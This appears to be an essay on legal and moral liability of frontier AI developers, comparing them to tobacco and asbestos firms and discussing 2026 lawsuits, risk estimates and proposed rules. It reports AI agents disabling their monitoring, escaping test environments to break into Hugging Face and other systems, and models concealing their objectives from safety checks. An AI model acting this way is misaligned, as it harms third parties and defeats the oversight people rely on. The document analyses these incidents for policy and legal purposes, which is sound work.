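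*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's complaint cites two of OpenAI's own publications against it. In one, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring. In the other, it found that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A developer that had never studied either question would have given the state less to quote, just as a carmaker that wrote no cost memo would give a jury less reason for anger. The duty to test from *Borel* would reduce this advantage of not investigating, because a claimant would not have to prove what the developer believed. But *Borel* protected workers who handled a product, so courts would have to extend the duty to protect a bystander such as Hugging Face from a model that was not yet on sale.

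### The eight state suits

Eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these states share lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical.

Most of their claims concern ChatGPT users. The states allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe and trustworthy although it had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people contemplating suicide or violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, and of using flattery and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent. OpenAI has said it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. These allegations follow the tobacco and Meta cases fairly closely,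 as do those in the Florida and Texas suits, which also name Sam Altman.

The eight complaints also cite the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa makes OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents a separate claim. Evidence for the claims about harm to teenagers may be useless for the claim about agent testing, and vice versa. For example, a memo showing that OpenAI knew its chatbot made teenagers dependent would not help prove that it knew its test environment was weak. Causation also differs, because Iowa can show that agents broke into a company's servers without having to separate the many possible causes of a teenager's depression.

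### Costs to people who did not agree

Hugging Face and its customers had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. In this respect the incident is more like leaded exhaust than cigarettes, because people cannot avoid a developer's experiments by refusing to use its products. California argues in its complaint that governments, businesses and ordinary internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from unsafe experiments.

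If a million organisations each spent an extra $1,000 on security because of such tests, the total would be $1 billion, but none of it would appear in the developer's accounts. A developer that considered only its own costs might refuse to spend $50 million on better containment, even though it would have made the $1 billion of spending unnecessary.

Amodei told CBS that he thinks of AI as "an experiment" and that Anthropic is trying to put guardrails on it. Fortune (2025) reported that when the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman to make such decisions, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." CBS noted at the time that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to test for safety, so elected representatives had not set the terms of the experiment either.

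A developer can reasonably defend AI research in general by arguing that the people it exposes to risk also benefit from AI, which makes the exchange fairer than the one an asbestos company offered its workers' families. But those benefits are a poor defence of weak containment, because the same research in a more secure environment could have provided nearly all of them.

California relies partly on public nuisance, which suits a danger that lies mostly in the future because a court can order a company to stop before the worst harm occurs. But the state has to show interference with a right the public shares, and a break-in at one company looks more like a private injury. California responds that any service that depends on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk next time.

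### The argument from competition

AI developers often justify their pace by pointing to their rivals. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without comparable safeguards. The company's reason, that it would add little extra risk, is Glover's "it makes no difference" argument.

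In early 2026 Anthropic amended a core commitment in that policy. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping model training while competitors continued. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Her criticism is harsh, but a company that claims to be the more responsible seller has to stay safer as competition increases. The amendment is some evidence that this is difficult.

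China makes the argument stronger, because an American law could bind every American developer but could not make a Chinese one slow down. Amodei has called China the country "with the greatest likelihood of surpassing the United States" in AI, and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He listed AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk.

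Even so, developers need to show that their own speed does not affect their rivals'. Anthropic explained the redactions in METR's assessment by saying that the evidence could accelerate other developers. A company whose findings can speed up its rivals helps set the pace of the race, so it cannot assume that the race would go just as fast without it.

Competition is also a better excuse for speed than for poor containment. If a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and spends two weeks securing its test environment, it keeps more than 90% of its lead. Competition with China would justify skipping that work only if the two weeks mattered more than the attacks the work would prevent.

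Unlike Ford, which fought a common standard, some AI developers have asked for one. Amodei has long called for regulation, and Brinsa reports that in September 2026 he urged the industry to slow down. OpenAI said in its reply to California that it wanted strong safety standards for the whole industry. The developers' lobbying on particular bills that would slow them down will be better evidence of whether they want regulation than their general statements of support.

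## Where the precedents fail for frontier AI developers

Cigarette makers denied for decades that their product killed people, whereas the heads of several frontier AI developers have said publicly that theirs might kill everyone. The AI case also differs because the worst harm has not happened, nobody can measure how likely it is, and it might leave no one alive to sue. Some of these differences might excuse a developer, some make its conduct worse, and some only change the question that a court or legislature has to answer.

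### The suit that quotes the developers' warnings

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They rely on California's unfair competition law, and Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that they call unlawful:

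- having AI systems improve themselves in a repeating cycle;
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack into other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The nonprofits also claim a public nuisance. No court had ruled on any of this by mid-November.

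The plaintiffs allege that the companies knowingly created the danger, as CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports, and much of their evidence is the executives' own statements. Knowledge has mattered in a California nuisance case before. In 2017, a state appeal court held three companies liable for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was hazardous.

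The quotations in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* differ a good deal in strength. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Google DeepMind researchers wrote that AI might match human intelligence by 2030 and could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said only that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", including keeping it under human control. A judge could find that Amodei knew of a grave risk but have little evidence that Zuckerberg did.

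Even Amodei's figure is far below practical certainty. It is good evidence that he knows of a risk, which may be enough for a nuisance claim about a hazard, but it does not show actual knowledge that the harm will happen. Recklessness fits better, but it also requires that the risk be unjustifiable.

### What candour removes and what it leaves

The argument against a candid developer goes like this:

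1. A company wrongs people if it exposes them to a grave risk that they have not accepted, unless it has a good enough justification.
2. The developer's leaders believe that their work creates such a risk.
3. Announcing the risk does not give people a way to refuse it.
4. So a developer that announces the danger and carries on is knowingly imposing a risk, and its honesty does not justify it.

A developer that is candid about the danger is not guilty of deception, the worst charge against the cigarette makers. But its candour strengthens the charge that it knowingly imposed the danger on others, because an executive who has put that danger at one in four cannot later claim that nobody thought of it. The third premise explains why this honesty does so little for bystanders. Smokers who read a candid warning in 1954 could have reduced their risk by quitting, whereas someone who reads Amodei's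 estimate and cancels a subscription to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, still faces the same danger.

The warnings do give legislators and independent researchers a chance to act. A developer that gives them has behaved better than one that holds the same beliefs and stays silent, even though the candid developer is easier to sue. If courts treat warnings as confessions, executives will stop giving them, much as a carmaker learns not to write a cost memo that could be used against it in court. A judge could avoid this by giving more weight to what the developer did after the warning than to the warning itself.

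Developers are also less candid in some places than in others. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 and told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) wrote that these might be the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing as downplaying the danger "quite a lot", because it covers existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary ones.

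### Whether the warnings are a distraction

Some critics think AI executives' warnings of catastrophe are a form of deception. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making. He argues that tobacco companies asked for more research into present harm, while AI executives shift attention to a future catastrophe. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed the call observed the moratorium. At the time, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the European Union's AI Act. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the warning about extinction, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

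This sequence fits a deliberate strategy, but it also fits people who were frightened and did not trust their rivals to stop. Kayser-Bril himself doubts there was a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza Hotel, and thinks the executives more likely noticed that the story worked.

Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* gives several reasons to think that the warnings about AI are sincere. Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. Most leaders of the richest technology companies dismissed the danger, though they would have had reason to promote it if such talk were good for business. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it "overhyped", and Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings. Altman and Amodei also began to sound more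 cheerful as their companies grew, which would be odd if they were using fear to attract business.

Company documents do not fit the distraction theory well either. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. If companies were using future harms to distract from present ones, the result should have been the opposite. The sample excludes companies that were not publicly traded, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so it does not cover the executives who warn most loudly. Still, it suggests that only some developers announce the danger.

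In 2026 the state attorneys general who sued OpenAI over harm to teenagers also sued over its autonomous agents, so concern about one danger has not kept the other out of court. A warning can still distract people from other dangers, even when it is sincere.

### A disputed probability

Researchers measured how deadly tobacco is by counting deaths, but the gravest harm from AI has not happened, so people can only guess how likely it is. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, collects some industry leaders' views, which differ widely. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, has compared AI to a microwave oven. Amodei gave a 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Shane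 Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

Surveys do not settle how dangerous frontier AI is. Saeri and colleagues report that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. But the study counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, which is far less severe than extinction.

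The disagreement does not excuse a developer whose own leaders think the danger is large. If I believe there is a one-in-six chance that a gun is loaded, I have no right to fire it at somebody just because my friend is sure it is empty. According to If Anyone Builds It, bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei's lower figure, 10 percent, is 10,000 times as high. Even if he has overestimated the danger a hundredfold, it is still 100 times the bridge engineers' limit, and it threatens far more people than a bridge failure would.

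The comparison is imperfect because the engineers based their figure on long experience with bridges, while Amodei based his on judgement. This uncertainty changes the question from whether companies lied about a harm that scientists had measured, as in the tobacco case, to how high a chance of harm an AI company may impose on other people, and who checks its guess. As with Exxon's forecasts, a cheap precaution needs less certainty to justify it than an expensive one.

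### Benefits large enough to matter

AI could benefit people far more than cigarettes, which offered pleasure and some relief from boredom. It might cure diseases and make most people much richer, as Amodei argued in a 2024 essay. If he is right, delaying AI would also lead to deaths, and a fair judgement of its developers has to take those deaths into account.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a one-year delay costs 6 million lives. Suppose also that a year of extra safety work would lower the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people alive. The delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers that chance by more than

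6 million / 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points.

For someone who puts the danger at 10%, speed is justified only if the extra year's work would remove less than a hundredth of that danger. The figures are invented and count only deaths, but they show that enormous benefits are a better argument for building AI than for building it quickly. The case for speed is strong only if the danger is tiny or the extra year would accomplish almost nothing. A developer might believe the year would accomplish almost nothing, for example because a less careful rival would catch up, but it would then be arguing from competition rather than from the benefits.

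### Developers are exposed too

Asbestos executives did not have to breathe the dust in their factories, but an AI catastrophe would also harm the developers who caused it. Their willingness to proceed anyway suggests that they think the gamble is worth taking, but it does little to show that they are right. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites Thomas Midgley, the chemist who developed leaded gasoline and got lead poisoning from the additive he insisted was safe. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who disputed the evidence against cigarettes, was himself a smoker.

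Developers' exposure to the same danger does not make the gamble fair either. If AI goes well, a founder may gain billions of dollars and a place in history, while a farmer in Bangladesh gains whatever benefits reach her. If it goes badly, both would lose their lives. The right to risk one's own life on a project one believes in does not include a right to risk hers.

### Governments want the technology

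A developer can also say that elected governments want it to continue. The Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale for fear of losing ground to China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In one dispute, the government wanted fewer limits than the developer did. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow every lawful use of them, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

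Government support for the developers moves some of the blame to the government. It would excuse the developers more fully if officials had examined their evidence and judged the risk acceptable, as a drug regulator is supposed to do. Officials who leave companies to regulate themselves have not made that judgment. A government that wants to buy the technology, or to beat a rival with it, is also a poor judge of the danger to people in other countries, who did not elect it.

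### Systems that act on their own

A cigarette does nothing until someone lights it, but California alleges in its suit over the break-in at Hugging Face that AI agents broke into computers nobody told them to attack. The nonprofits list further incidents in their complaint, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and an attempt to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico.

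The law offers fairly good grounds for holding a developer responsible for these acts even if it did not choose them. Under US law, someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable if it escapes and injures a neighbour, however strong the cage was, because keeping the tiger created the danger. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) add in *Catastrophic Liability* that nuclear operators stay liable for harm done by outsiders if their security was inadequate. If a nuclear operator can be liable for what an intruder does, a developer has little basis for denying responsibility for what its own agent does.

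When AI agents act autonomously, it is harder to establish what their developer knew. Courts attribute to a corporation what its employees know, and an AI agent is not an employee. Hundreds of agents could attack an outside company without anyone at the developer knowing. The activity logs may record everything, but the developer counts as knowing what they contain only once someone there reads them or deliberately avoids reading them.

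Anthropic told investors that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that they have become better at evading some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives. The company said its ability to measure whether a model is behaving as intended "may decline as a result". The older scandals came to light partly because insiders such as Harley Copp at Ford were willing to talk, and a laboratory with few human researchers would have few such insiders.

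### When blame comes too late

Every remedy in the six cases came after people had died. Johns-Manville's victims could file claims because many of them were still alive, the courts were open, and the company still had assets to put into a trust. A catastrophe on the scale developers describe could remove any of these conditions.

A large enough catastrophe would leave Anthropic judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay most of the damages it owed. The company warned in its October filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident, and the nonprofits quote the same warning from an amended version dated 10 November. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion. At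 the US Transportation Department's figure of $13.7 million per life, an accident that killed a million people would do $13.7 trillion of harm, and the cash would cover less than 1% of that.

The nuclear industry has the same difficulty. Kierans and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for a reactor accident at the maximum that insurance can cover. Victims are paid quickly up to the cap, but this doesn't make reactors safer. Reactors are tolerable under this arrangement mainly because inspectors can act before an accident.

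### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that courts should award punitive damages when an AI system causes modest harm that could easily have been a disaster. The developer would then pay for the risk of a disaster before one happened, because it could never pay for the damage afterwards.

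Suppose a research programme has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $20 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $2 billion a year. Suppose it also has a one-in-five chance each year of a break-in that costs some company $5 million. For the developer to face the whole expected harm, a court would have to add

$2 billion / 0.2 = $10 billion

to the $5 million in compensation. A developer that expected such awards would gladly spend $1 billion on containment that removed most of the danger.

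The proposal's great merit is that it doesn't require a catastrophe, but US constitutional law would limit it. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will seldom be lawful. That would limit the award in this example to about $45 million, too little to have much effect. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not punish a company directly for injuring people who aren't part of the lawsuit, which would include nearly everyone a near miss endangered.

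Jurors would also have to put a number on the 1-in-10,000 chance. The developer's internal estimate would be the best evidence, so the developer would have another reason not to make one. The prospect of a $10 billion award would also be a strong incentive to conceal a break-in, so the scheme would need compulsory incident reporting. The scheme fails completely if the first serious accident is the catastrophe. Weil's approach looks most useful for dangers that produce frequent small warnings, which seems to be true of agents escaping from test environments.

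### Rules that act before the harm

The nonprofits want a court to step in even earlier. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are doubtful about suing to prevent an AI catastrophe. US courts have usually blocked a nuisance in advance only if the harm was close to certain, and a disputed 25% chance does not meet that standard. A judge might more readily forbid a practice that has already injured someone, such as testing hacking agents on a machine that can reach the internet.

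Legislators and the developers themselves have proposed other rules:

| Rule | Who decides | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval before release | A regulator | Accidents during training and testing |
| A pause after a warning sign | The developer, unless a law requires it | Dangers that give no sign, or that the developer plays down |
| An agreed limit on capability | The developers, unless a government adopts it | Abilities that the chosen measure does not capture |

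In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals before it, none of them law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The developer would have to show that the model is safe enough, which reverses Kehoe's rule for leaded gasoline. But a rule about releases would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test. Regulators can also approve too readily, as the FDA did with OxyContin's label. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go further by putting government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

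Developers can pause much faster than that. Claims Journal reports that after Florida asked a court in September to restrict OpenAI's work, the company said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume without more safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and explains that a research model had gained limited internet access. The episode weakens the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. But the pause was short, and OpenAI alone judged when the new safeguards were good enough.

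On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested gauging ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The smoking-machine tests used on low-tar cigarettes were gamed in much the same way.

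An agreement would also face an obstacle in antitrust law. In September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of breaking that law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Two months later, the nonprofits sued the same four companies, along with Meta, for refusing to stop. Congress could resolve the conflict by setting the limits itself or by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law. An exemption would need outside supervision, because rivals can misuse a safety agreement, as the cigarette makers did in 1953.
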